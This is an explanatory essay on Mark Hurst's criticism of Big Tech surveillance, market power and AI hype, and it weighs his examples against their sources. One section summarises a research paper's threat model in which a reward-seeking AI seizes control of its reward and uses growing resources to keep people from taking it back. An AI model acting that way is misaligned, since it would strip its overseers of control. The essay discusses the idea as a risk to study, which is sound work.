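# Mark Hurst on Big Tech power, surveillance and AI

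## Who is Mark Hurst, and what was the case against Big Tech before the AI boom?

Mark Hurst is a New York technology writer, consultant and radio host who argues that the largest technology companies hold too much power and too much data about the public. He founded the consultancy Creative Good in 1997 and has written its email newsletter since 1998. Since 2017 he has also presented *Techtonic*, a weekly talk show on WFMU, an independent radio station in Jersey City, New Jersey. Artificial intelligence has recently become one of his main subjects. He treats it largely as a new tool for companies he was already criticising, and his view of it depends on his earlier case against them. He summarised that case in a June 2018 column calling for the break-up of Big Tech.

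### Career and outlets

Hurst holds bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from MIT, according to Creative Good's *About Mark Hurst*. He left the university's Media Lab in the mid-1990s, just as the web was starting. Before founding his own company, he was director of product development at Yoyodyne, an early internet marketing firm (Row, *Mark Hurst*, 2003). In a July 2024 interview on the podcast Minter Dialogue, Hurst recalled that Microsoft dominated personal computing at the time, and that he thought its software was poor and its conduct unethical. The web let small teams build their own interfaces without following Microsoft's rules, and Hurst thought they would need advice on how to do it well.

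Hurst's central advice, which he later set out in the book *Customers Included*, was that a company should watch its customers before it builds anything. He thinks the worst question a researcher can ask customers is what they want, because they are not designers. But they can show better than anyone how they go through a task and where they have trouble. The researcher uses this to identify a "key unmet need", and the company builds for that need instead of for the boss's pet project. In Hurst's view, a good product helps customers accomplish their own goals and still makes the company money. He has judged the technology giants by the same standard ever since and does not claim it is neutral, saying in the interview, "I apply ethical judgments all day, every day."

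In 2003 he started the Gel conference (short for Good Experience Live), where speakers from many fields discussed what makes an experience good. Jimmy Wales gave his first talk about Wikipedia there in 2005, according to Gel's history. Hurst suspended the conference after 2016, when he saw technology companies turning to exploitative products, and launched *Techtonic* the next year to warn about where the industry was heading. Gel returned in October 2026.

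Each 58-minute episode of *Techtonic* consists mainly of interviews with authors, journalists and other guests, who do not always share Hurst's opinions. More than 40 stations in North America and Europe carry the show, according to the US National Federation of Community Broadcasters (NFCB). It is WFMU's first syndicated show in over 65 years, according to *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2026), a programme listing from the Hudson Valley station WGXC.

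Creative Good's newsletter is free, but it earns money when readers become paying members, which lets them post in a private forum. Hurst (2021) launched the memberships in *Announcing the Creative Good community* at $60 for six months or $100 for a year, and invited people who feel that Big Tech has too much power to join. The company also sells user research, product advice, workshops and talks to organisations, including one called "AI for Customers", according to Creative Good's *Services*. A separate subscription funds Good Todo, a to-do list that Hurst markets as free of tracking. He therefore earns some of his living from people who already distrust Big Tech. This does not make his examples false, but it is a reason to check them against their original sources.

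### From adviser to critic

An early sign of the change came in February 2013, when Google was showing journalists Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display. In *The Google Glass feature no one is talking about*, Hurst (2013) asked what it was like to be near someone wearing them, whereas most reviewers described wearing them.

Hurst imagined one person wearing Google Glass on a bus and recording the other passengers. The video would go to Google's servers, where facial recognition could match each face to the real names people had given to Google Plus, the company's social network, and speech-to-text software could turn their conversation into searchable text. Years later, a company or government agency could look up anything a passenger had said within earshot. Hurst presented this as something Google could technically do with tools it already had, not as a forecast. He was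 asking his usual question as a consultant, what the experience is like, about people who had never bought the product. The column went viral and was translated into six languages.

Hurst (2021) gave his fullest account of losing confidence in the industry eight years later. *Why I'm losing faith in UX* divides the history of user experience (UX), the trade of designing websites and apps around the people who use them, into three periods. From 1997 to 2007, companies paid to learn about their customers because better products brought in money. From 2008 to 2018, design teams lost influence. Hurst blames this partly on finance specialists who left Wall Street for Silicon Valley around the time of the crash and brought a get-rich-quick outlook with them, after which executives cared more about data and algorithms than design. After Hurst gave a talk at a large travel company in 2014, a designer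 there told him, "We're lying to our users." The designer explained that managers regularly ordered misleading designs, and profits apparently rose as a result.

In the last period, which Hurst thought was well under way by 2021, the job had become deceiving users. He suggested that UX now stood for "user exploitation". His main example was Amazon's paid membership, Prime. A Norwegian consumer group had complained that cancelling it took six pages, each nudging the customer to stay. Hurst chose Amazon because its founder, Jeff Bezos, had told interviewers for years that customer experience was the company's whole strategy.

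The evidence for this history is thin. It rests on Hurst's memory of his clients, one unnamed designer and a few cases, with no measure of how common misleading design was in 2000 or in 2020. The designer Scott Berkun answered in *How To Put Faith in Design* that companies are not generally altruistic and hire people only to serve their stated goals. He pointed out that the public had to shame car makers for years before they fitted seat belts, and fight for decades before cigarette makers admitted that smoking was unhealthy. Hurst's own memories of Microsoft in the 1990s support Berkun's argument. The objection weakens the idea of a golden age more than the complaint about present conduct. If Berkun is right, persuading companies to treat customers well was never going to be enough, and someone outside them has to apply pressure. Hurst had reached much the same view by 2018.

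### Big Tech, surveillance capitalism and antitrust

Hurst usually calls the largest technology companies "Big Tech". In the Minter Dialogue interview he listed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Facebook, but acknowledged that some people would count four. He still says Google and Facebook, though their parent companies are now called Alphabet and Meta. He regularly accuses these companies of pursuing "growth at any cost", whatever the harm to users, workers or rivals.

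Surveillance capitalism is a business model in which companies make money by recording people's behaviour and using the records to predict or influence it. Search engines and social networks are usually free to use. The companies that run them log what people look for, read and click on, estimate what they are likely to do next, and charge advertisers to reach those most likely to respond. More records improve the estimates, so the companies have a reason to record more and to keep people on their services longer.

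Antitrust law targets monopolies and unfair limits on competition, and its strongest remedy is to break a company up. Hurst blames antitrust's weakness against the internet giants on a doctrine that the American judge Robert Bork helped to define and that has prevailed for about 40 years. He sums it up as "if it's free, it's not a monopoly", though he admits that he is oversimplifying. Bork argued that courts should ask whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, and in practice courts looked mainly for higher prices. A free service has no price to raise, so someone who thinks that users give up their data in exchange for it will find that this test misses most of the harm.

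### The column of June 2018

*Breaking Up (Big Tech) Is Hard To Do* (Hurst, 2018), a short column dated 21 June 2018, covers Google, Facebook and Amazon in turn. It consists mostly of press reports, and Hurst comments on some of them. Most of its factual claims therefore come from the newspapers and websites he quotes. Hurst chose the reports and drew his own conclusion from them.

The *Boston Globe* argued that Google controls what people find, and that no company in history had held so much control over what people know and think. Google could adjust its results pages to promote its own websites and send competitors to "digital oblivion". The *Globe* added that Google had spent more on federal lobbying the year before than any other company.

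The claim about total data collection comes from *The Verge*, a technology news site, which had reported on a 2016 internal Google video called "The Selfish Ledger". The video presented a concept for how collecting all of people's data could reshape society. Hurst called it "Nightmare material, courtesy of Google." The video is evidence that some people at Google were willing to imagine such a system, but much weaker evidence that Google meant to build it. It does undercut one easy reply to the 2013 Glass column, that nobody at Google thought in such terms.

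Hurst also pointed readers to DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose founder, Gabriel Weinberg, had been a guest on *Techtonic*, and to an article reporting that it made a profit without tracking its users. If search can be profitable that way, tracking is a choice rather than a necessity for a free service. But DuckDuckGo is a small firm, and its profit doesn't show that Google would earn anything like its present income without tracking.

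The Facebook items concern promises about privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had testified to Congress that April, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Hurst quoted David Carroll, a professor at the Parsons design school, as saying that Zuckerberg had lied to Congress. Hurst himself then proposed that the authorities charge Facebook the $3.4 trillion he said it owed for violating its consent decree, liquidate the company, and spend the proceeds on a "citizen-owned, non-addictive, democracy-respectful social network". The decree, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to keep its promises to users about privacy.

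Hurst took the $3.4 trillion from a calculation by Jason Kint, who runs a trade association of online publishers. No court had ordered Facebook to pay that sum, and the commission settled with the company in 2019 for $5 billion. Hurst was at least half joking, but he described a possible penalty as a debt.

The case against Amazon concerns only surveillance. BoingBoing had reported that a Portland woman's Echo, a voice-controlled home speaker, recorded a conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. Amazon said it had investigated and found "an extremely rare occurrence". The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon was selling facial recognition software called Rekognition to help the authorities identify suspects in surveillance footage. The American Civil Liberties Union and other civil-rights groups had written to Bezos about possible misuse.

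Amazon said the Portland recording was an accident, but it sold Rekognition on purpose, so the sale is better evidence of its aims. CNN had advised worried Echo owners to unplug their devices or behave at home as if they had an audience. "Thanks, CNN, we'll try to be more compliant from now on!" Hurst wrote. His joke touches on a harm that would remain even if no Echo malfunctioned again, since people who think a device may be listening start to watch what they say.

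In the column, Hurst criticizes Big Tech's market power and its data collection but doesn't explain how the two connect. Each plausibly reinforces the other, because users who have nowhere else to go cannot easily refuse to hand over their data, and a company with more data than its rivals is harder to displace.

### Technofatalism

Hurst opened the column with people who say that the problem is too difficult, that someone else should do something, or that one person can't make a difference. He called this attitude "technofatalism", a word he took from the historian Marie Hicks, now Mar Hicks of the University of Virginia. Hicks described it as "the sullen twin of technophilia", because both "assume tech can and will determine society". Enthusiasts expect technology to improve society and fatalists expect it to do damage, and neither view leaves people much to decide. Hicks said people had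 "a fighting chance", but did not promise that resistance would succeed.

This works well against the belief that nothing can be done, but less well against doubts about what one person can do. Someone may be convinced that Congress could break up Google and still reasonably doubt that closing a single account will change anything. In 2018, Hurst suggested action at both levels. He told readers how to delete their Facebook accounts and where to find alternatives to Google, and he also wanted break-ups and took an interest in platforms run as co-operatives. Hurst (2023), in *A new year to make tech better*, compared Amazon's growth with the struggles of independent bookshops and found it hard to conclude that ethical business comes out ahead in the end.

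Hicks has since applied the same reasoning to AI. In the UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A*, Hicks recalled that in 2023 technology companies, school districts and university administrators pressed people to start using generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound. Hicks thought these groups skipped the discussion of whether to adopt it.

Hurst began writing about AI gradually. His June 2018 column already linked to a *Techtonic* interview with Meredith Broussard, who wrote *Artificial Unintelligence*, and Rekognition was an AI product, though Hurst listed it under surveillance. He devoted a column to AI in 2022. In January 2023 he took up a Mastodon user's report that Adobe, which makes photo-editing software, was adding customers' pictures to a machine-learning training set unless they opted out. Adobe employees replied that the company was trustworthy and explained how to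 change the setting. Hurst saw this as another case of a company taking customers' data by default, though now the data was used to train software. By the winter of 2024–25, AI had become a regular subject of the newsletter, and in April 2025 Creative Good published a column titled "AI is creating a frictionless surveillance state".

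## How does Hurst say AI turns collected data against people?

Hurst's main account of how AI harms people is *AI is already turning against you. We can fix it* (Hurst, 2022), published in September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He warned that anyone who sells a company a surveillance system can also use it to watch that company, from new hires to the chief executive. The data goes into the seller's AI system and, he wrote, "eventually comes back, weaponized, against you".

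A product records what people do, and its owner pools the records of many people or businesses. Software draws conclusions from the pool, such as which products sell best or who has criticised the government. Then the owner, or someone else with access, uses those conclusions against the people in the records.

Drawing conclusions from a large archive used to take a lot of staff, which limited what anyone could do with it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Software that reads them all cheaply would expose far more people to scrutiny, even if no new reports were filed. East Germany's network of human informants looks archaic by comparison, according to Schneier on Security's *AI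 Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). But a state that employs enough people can do great harm this way without AI, as East Germany did.

AI can also lead to more data collection. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian describes a "surveillance ratchet", in which a company that has gathered data for its own predictions can also sell it to others who want to make predictions.

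Hurst's examples vary in how well the evidence supports them, and AI is much more important in some than in others.

### Microsoft's productivity scores

Hurst wrote that the current version of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel, was full of spyware and tracked people by default. His main evidence was a November 2020 thread by the researcher Wolfie Christl, who had found that a new feature calculated "productivity scores" and showed employers data on individual workers unless someone turned that setting off. Microsoft also encouraged companies to share employee data so they could compare themselves with other organisations, which gave Microsoft data from many employers.

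A week after the thread, on 1 December 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing user names from the feature. Its measures of communication, meetings and similar activity would now cover only the organisation as a whole. Microsoft added that it had never designed the score to rate individuals, which is odd because the preview version had shown each person's actions over 28 days alongside their name.

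Hurst quoted Christl's thread almost two years later without mentioning the change, so his column misrepresents what a manager could see in the scores by 2022. The complaint about Microsoft's own access is stronger, because the announcement restricted what employers could see and did not address what Microsoft received.

Hurst's claim that Microsoft would use this data against its customers came from the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow said that Microsoft would pass a customer's metrics to the customer's competitors, and "might" use the data to compete with the customer. Christl's thread describes comparisons between organisations, which would reveal less than giving one firm another's records. Hurst nevertheless concluded without qualification that the data comes back as a weapon, and gave no case in which Microsoft had used it that way.

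AI has little to do with this example. Microsoft calculated the productivity score, which ranged from 0 to 800, by adding eight category scores of up to 100 each. A manager who wanted to spy on staff needed only the activity records and the names.

### Amazon and its sellers

The evidence against Amazon is stronger. Amazon sells its own products on the marketplace it runs for independent merchants, so it can see its competitors' sales figures. Hurst cited an April 2020 *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon employees often consulted those figures when developing own-brand products, contrary to what the company had told Congress.

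The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2020) reached a similar preliminary finding, that sellers' private data, including their orders, revenues and visitor numbers, flowed directly into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business. Amazon could then focus on the best-selling products and adjust its offers to undercut those sellers.

Hurst called this use of seller data illegal, but the European Commission had given only a preliminary view when he wrote, and it later closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. He also didn't mention that Amazon had offered, two months before his column, to stop using private seller data in its competing retail business (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2022).

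The Commission made that promise binding in December 2022. It lasts five years and covers employees and automated tools, according to IEU Monitoring's *EU Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022). An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach without proving an antitrust violation. The promise applies only in the European Economic Area, so it doesn't protect merchants on Amazon's American site.

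Hurst's "perfect example" of the practice was a camera bag that Amazon copied from a small company, Peak Design, for its Basics brand. The resemblance is weak evidence that Amazon looked at Peak Design's private figures, since anyone can buy a bag and copy it.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Amazon used data from 800,000 active sellers in the EU to decide what to launch, what to charge and how much to stock. An employee can look up one seller's sales without AI, but using data from this many sellers requires automation, whether or not one calls the software AI.

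### The arrest of Rumeysa Ozturk

By 2025, Hurst was applying the same argument to governments. Creative Good's *AI is creating a frictionless surveillance state* (2025) opens with a video of masked agents handcuffing Rumeysa Ozturk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, outside her Boston-area home. A year earlier, she had co-written a student newspaper article criticising the university's position on the Israel-Palestine conflict. Hurst asked why such a mild article would lead to an arrest.

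Hurst found "a clue, I think" in a report by the news site Axios that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme in which staff would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. They would look for apparent support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups. Hurst concluded that Ozturk was a victim of a partnership between Big Tech and the White House.

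Hurst was guessing when he linked the arrest to the programme, though both were real. Later testimony suggested a simpler explanation. A Homeland Security official said at a July 2025 trial over the deportation policy that many of the names his office investigated came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. The site had a page on Ozturk that cited the article. A federal judge ordered her release in May 2025.

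Hurst also wrote that Big Tech was compiling records of people's lives and handing them to the government without resistance. He pointed to the chief executives who had stood beside the president at the inauguration, but named no company that had supplied data on Ozturk. The government can also get such data in other ways. The immigration agency ICE buys it, according to Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn't coming. It's here*, and Venkatasubramanian wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that ICE was also using medical and financial information people had given the government in confidence.

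The government didn't need AI to find one article by a named student. Officials could also read tens of thousands of accounts by hand, but the work involved would force them to choose whom to investigate. AI removes much of that work, which is the best argument for Hurst's word "frictionless".

### Licence plate readers in Norfolk

Police in Norfolk, Virginia, use 176 roadside cameras from Flock Safety to record passing cars. Creative Good's *What data does in secret* (2025) describes how Lee Schmidt, a retired Navy veteran, sued the city over them. Hurst argued that most people don't realise how much such data can reveal, including where they usually drive and whom they meet, and he described this and other surveillance as "all secret."

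The cameras stand in plain view on poles beside busy roads, and the police chief had boasted about how hard they were to avoid. But drivers can't see who searches the database, or why.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) explains how the system works. The cameras photograph nearly every vehicle travelling in one direction, day and night, and AI reads the licence plates. The software also records each vehicle's make, colour and distinctive features, such as roof racks and bumper stickers. Police can search for a plate or a description, or ask for an alert when a particular car passes. AI is essential because no police force could employ enough people to read and index all those photographs.

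Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and that of his fellow plaintiff, Crystal Arrington, about 325 times. But the police had never searched for either car outside the lawsuit. WHRO (2026) reported that officials say the cameras help them find missing people and stolen vehicles and lower homicide rates.

The legal dispute is about the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements. Schmidt and Arrington therefore had to show that the cameras revealed something close to the whole of a person's movements.

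Judge Mark Davis let the case proceed in February 2025 but ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. The cameras stood in only 75 clusters across a city of 66 square miles, and they fully matched each plaintiff's plate an average of two or three times a day. On days with several sightings, about 45 to 50 minutes passed between them on average. Davis warned that such a system could become too intrusive at some point, but found that Norfolk's had not done so yet.

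Three months earlier, Hurst had presented it as settled law that collecting data on this scale violates the Fourth Amendment. That was the plaintiffs' argument, which courts had almost uniformly rejected in similar cases. He also quoted their 2024 complaint that police could look back over at least 30 days. By the time of the column, a new state law had led Norfolk to cut the usual period to 21 days, though officers could keep downloaded data longer.

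Schmidt and Arrington said in their appeal that Norfolk officers had given "protestor identification" and a search for a stolen pet as reasons for using the database, according to *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), Crow's Nest's summary of a report in *The Virginian-Pilot*. If they are right, this is better evidence for Hurst's fears than anything in his column, because it is about what officers did with the data, not just what they could do.

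Judges elsewhere have since disagreed about these cameras, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search had returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. Hill called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected her reasoning and said the cameras provide only snapshots of a car on a public road.

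Search results seem less like snapshots as police search more cameras together. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said authorities were worried about her safety. Anderson (2026), in *Flock is catching flak*, reported that some experts worry more about software that combines police data from many sources. Hurst had similarly noted that licence plate data was only one of many records of daily life, along with video from Amazon's Ring doorbells and data from internet-connected household devices.

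Hurst usually uses "Big Tech" to mean companies much larger than Flock. Judging by Norfolk, a company of Flock's size seems able to do what he describes if enough police forces buy its product.

### Meta's glasses and chatbots

In 2013, Hurst imagined someone wearing Google Glass on a bus and identifying the other passengers. Creative Good's *Ditch the spy glasses and shun the Zuckholes* (2024) describes how two Harvard students came very close to this with software that identified strangers in images from Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses and sent their personal details to the wearer's phone within seconds.

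The demonstration showed that this was possible, but the students supplied the facial recognition, not Meta. It is therefore evidence of what the glasses allow, but gives little evidence of what Meta intended. AI is essential because no human could recognise strangers from millions of photographs. The glasses are less essential because a phone camera would also work, though people are more likely to notice a phone pointed at them.

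Hurst was suspicious of chatbots for similar reasons. *Sassy AIs are not the problem* (Hurst, 2023) predicted that the largest technology companies would use chatbots to extend "their empires of surveillance and manipulation". When Meta launched a chatbot app in spring 2025, Creative Good's *Why you should reject Zuck's chatbots* (2025) warned that the app was always tracking what people said to it. Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that chatbots could help lonely people, and Hurst replied that Zuckerberg had made a fortune from apps that helped cause the loneliness.

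Meta soon confirmed part of the prediction when it announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbot to choose the posts and ads they saw. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about sensitive subjects like religion, health or politics, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could avoid it only by not using the chatbot.

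That is clear evidence of data extraction for profit. Whether it is also manipulation depends on one's view of targeted advertising. Readers have some reason to be wary of Meta's assurances about sensitive subjects because, as Venkatasubramanian noted, a jury found in August 2025 that the company had broken California privacy law by intentionally recording the health information of millions of women through Flo, a period-tracking app.

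Chatbots differ from Hurst's other examples because the AI also collects the data. People may tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search engine or post online. The *Techtonic* episode page *Chris Gilliard on what AI is really for* (Hurst, 2024) links to interviews in which Sam Altman of OpenAI described an AI that knows everything about its user's life and speculated that a court might subpoena it.

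### Predictive AI

Predictive AI is software that scores people or events to make or guide decisions, such as whom to hire or how long to pay for a patient's care. Creative Good's *Predictive AI is everywhere, and it doesn't work* (2024) relies mainly on *AI Snake Oil*, a book by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Hurst agreed with them that predictive AI fails today and probably always will.

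In one of their examples, a hospital sent pneumonia patients who also had asthma to intensive care, so they recovered faster. Because of that faster recovery, an AI system classed them as needing less care. In another example, hiring software favoured candidates who had a bookcase behind them in their video interviews.

Hurst's most serious example is UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer. He quoted the book as saying that the company threatened to fire employees who disagreed with its AI too often, and that more than 90% of the AI's decisions were wrong. That figure comes from a lawsuit against the insurer and is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average, so the error rate across all decisions could be much lower.

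Another of Hurst's sources gives better evidence of harm. According to internal documents obtained by the news site Stat, managers told staff in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 they narrowed the margin to 1%. These targets left staff little room to correct the algorithm's mistakes, whatever its error rate. Hurst added that UnitedHealth had tuned the software for maximum profit. This is plausible, since shorter stays save an insurer money, but the targets alone don't prove it.

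The psychologist Michael Inzlicht disagreed with the book's conclusion, arguing in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that human decisions are also biased and inconsistent, and that AI usually does better. Narayanan told MIT CSAIL that tools for predicting crime are generally less than 70% accurate, only slightly better than a coin flip. But that number alone doesn't show whether people predict better, because a judge without the tool might do worse.

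Inzlicht's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to use a prediction at all. It matters less in the UnitedHealth case, where the complaint is that staff couldn't overrule the software. An insurer could put the same pressure on its employees without AI, but an algorithm gives managers a precise number to enforce for every patient. Hurst also pointed out that people may never learn that AI was involved in a decision, which makes the decision harder for them to challenge.

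## Why does Hurst fear the companies more than the machines?

Hurst's September 2022 column on AI was partly a reply to a recent *Vice* article, which reported that researchers from Oxford and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thought a superintelligent machine was likely to wipe out humanity. Hurst found the article amusing and wrote that one could say AI was already taking over the world, in the form of "unethical corporate behemoths" rather than robots.

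### The company as a runaway AI

Hurst credited this idea to writers such as Charlie Stross, a science fiction author who argued in a 2017 talk that corporations are slow AIs. People created them, but they pursue goals of their own, chiefly profit, and can replace almost anyone who works for them. Hurst didn't set out his reasoning step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. People fear an AI that would pursue a single goal with great power and no regard for anyone in its way.
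2. The largest technology companies already behave like that. They pursue growth at any cost and use AI to squash "industry after industry".
3. Stories about a robot takeover hide this from the public.
4. The stories also make Google, one of the companies doing the damage, look like the only one that can help.

He concluded that the public should tackle the companies first.

The paper Hurst was mocking helps his comparison. In it, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an AI that learns by earning a reward, such as a number on a screen that people raise when the AI does well. The AI can't tell from experience alone whether its goal is to do well or to make the number go up. If it were capable enough, it would have reason to seize control of the number and then use more and more resources to stop people taking it back. Something similar can go wrong in a company. Profit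 is supposed to show that customers are satisfied, but managers may find that misleading customers raises profits too, as they apparently did at the travel company where Hurst spoke in 2014.

Unlike the imagined machine, a company depends on employees who can refuse orders, resign or talk to reporters, and courts can fine it or break it up. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after three years training advanced models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". The more work a company hands over to AI, the fewer employees it has who could resign or speak out. Stross's comparison is therefore also a reason to worry about the machines. A badly chosen goal that does harm when thousands of people pursue it slowly could do more when software pursues it quickly.

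### Do takeover stories serve the companies?

Hurst accused Google of presenting itself as "the only possible hero who can fight the Sludge Monster", but his evidence was poor. The passages he quoted do not describe Google as a rescuer, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Oxford. The third, Hutter, had posts at both DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Google told *Vice* after the article appeared that he had done this work for the university.

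Transformer's *Think people hate AI now wait until it takes their jobs* later gave a better example. It reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that many people building AI talk of a 25% chance of destroying the world and then race ahead "because otherwise those bad guys will do it first". A developer who reasons this way does cast itself as the hero. But Altman was asking the industry to talk less about doom, which suggests he didn't think such talk was good for business. Transformer also quoted the writer Tyler Austin Harper, who thought it was poor public relations to advertise a product whose best case was mass layoffs and whose worst was extinction.

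Some of the people giving these warnings evidently mean them. Gilman recounts that two Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of it happening before the decade ends at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems, said the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy, and that constant attention to it has made AI's present harms worse. But even he welcomed Coxon's thread for showing what people inside the companies think, and he also defended Coxon against several personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026).

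Whether people are sincere doesn't determine whether they are right. Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, noticed that after the heads of the largest American AI companies asked the government to restrain them, many people decided that AI wasn't a real threat. He replied that AI's leaders may be liars, but "their products can still create worldwide disaster". This is a good answer to Hurst too, because Google's motives in 2022, whatever they were, don't affect whether an AI would try to seize control of its reward.

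### Toby Ord and the order of priorities

Hurst had already argued about this with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. On the 20 April 2020 episode of *Techtonic*, Hurst said he was sceptical about AI taking over the world, and Ord put the odds at 1 in 10. In his book *The Precipice*, published the month before, Ord gave that figure for an existential catastrophe caused by AI within the next hundred years, based on his considered judgement rather than a calculation.

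When Hurst recalled the exchange two years later, he put an exclamation mark after the odds but did not argue against them. He wrote that plenty of present risks, namely "gaping inequality, climate change, predatory monopolies", were "worth addressing first".

Whether they should come first depends on the odds of a takeover. If the chance is one in a million, Hurst's order of priorities is sensible. At one in ten it is hard to defend, because any precautions have to be in place before the machine exists. Hurst gave no number of his own and didn't say what was wrong with Ord's. He could have objected that it had no real basis, as the writer Denise Hearn later said of Hubinger's 10%, but that would not be a reason to treat the chance as zero.

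The two sets of concerns also need not compete. A law that made AI companies pay for the damage they cause, or let outsiders inspect their systems, would help against both surveillance and a loss of control. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. They reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about the immediate harms, which they cared about more throughout. This is fairly strong evidence against Hurst's claim that takeover stories hide present problems from the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators and charities, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two.

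### "AI" as a marketing term

By June 2025 Hurst had a second reason to distrust talk of powerful machines: the word "AI" hardly means anything. Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) draws on *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who were guests on *Techtonic* that week. They call "AI" a marketing term that "doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies" and suggest replacing it with something ridiculous, such as SALAMI, an acronym Stefano Quintarelli invented in 2019. Asking whether a SALAMI will have emotions is supposed to show how silly it is to ask the same about AI.

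Hurst added the point about monopolies. In his view, investors, start-ups and above all Big Tech put AI into every product "whether users want it or not" so that they can say their products use AI. He did not object to automation itself, and repeated Bender and Hanna's example of the automatic blood-pressure monitor, which does a routine task and frees medical staff for more important work.

Hurst (2024) had collected examples of unwanted AI for *What if no one wants AI?*, a *Techtonic* episode from the previous autumn. They included dumbbells that use AI to count repetitions and a $10,000 "smart" basketball hoop in a New York park. The hoop had lost its internet connection within a week or so, while players used the ordinary hoops nearby. LinkedIn had already switched on a setting that let it train AI on users' data. Most of the episode's published notes are extracts from other writers,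 including a CNN report on a study in which people were less willing to buy a vacuum cleaner or a television if the description mentioned AI.

That study complicates the argument, because if the word puts customers off, companies can't be using it mainly to attract them. Investors are a likelier audience, and Hurst said people were "literally" invested in the idea. The hoop's maker had raised $11 million, and the dumbbells' maker $5 million.

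Customers are paying for AI, which makes the claim that nobody wants it harder to defend. Hurst's 2024 notes said the bubble showed "signs of impending collapse", and a year later Bender and Hanna (2025) listed "No one wants to pay for ChatGPT" among the topics of *Drag It All To Hell*, an episode of their podcast. But Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, so it remains unclear whether the business will last.

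The technology has also improved a great deal. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and that November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This progress contradicts Hurst's statement that the promises about AI are "nothing but a con".

Several of Hurst's other criticisms are fair even if AI works. The word "AI" covers too many different systems, and success at proving a theorem isn't evidence that hiring software judges applicants fairly. People may also not want a feature that works well, especially if it sends their data to the company that made it. Good results also don't guarantee that the benefits are widely shared. In Creative Good's *A path opens* (2026), Hurst asked whether Big Tech had cured cancer, solved climate change or shortened the working week, as he said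 it had promised.

Hurst's fear of the companies is easier to justify if AI works, because companies gain far more power from software that works as they claim. He has called AI an empty promise and has also said that Big Tech is using it to crush whole industries. Both can be true of different products, since even a bad algorithm can deny someone nursing care.

### Rivals of Big Tech, or dependants?

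Two leading American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not part of Big Tech when Hurst began criticising it, but he gives the difference little importance. Creative Good's *You might get hit by "Musk droppings"* (2025) describes OpenAI's Sam Altman as "one of the oligarchs".

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined AI developers' ties with Big Tech in a January 2025 staff report, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out through their cloud businesses. In return for investing, they received a share of the developers' equity or revenue and some rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

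FTC staff warned that such deals could make it expensive for developers to change suppliers, leave other firms short of computing power, and give the cloud companies confidential technical and business information about the developers. The last risk closely resembles Hurst's complaint about Amazon and its sellers, because Amazon and Google sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

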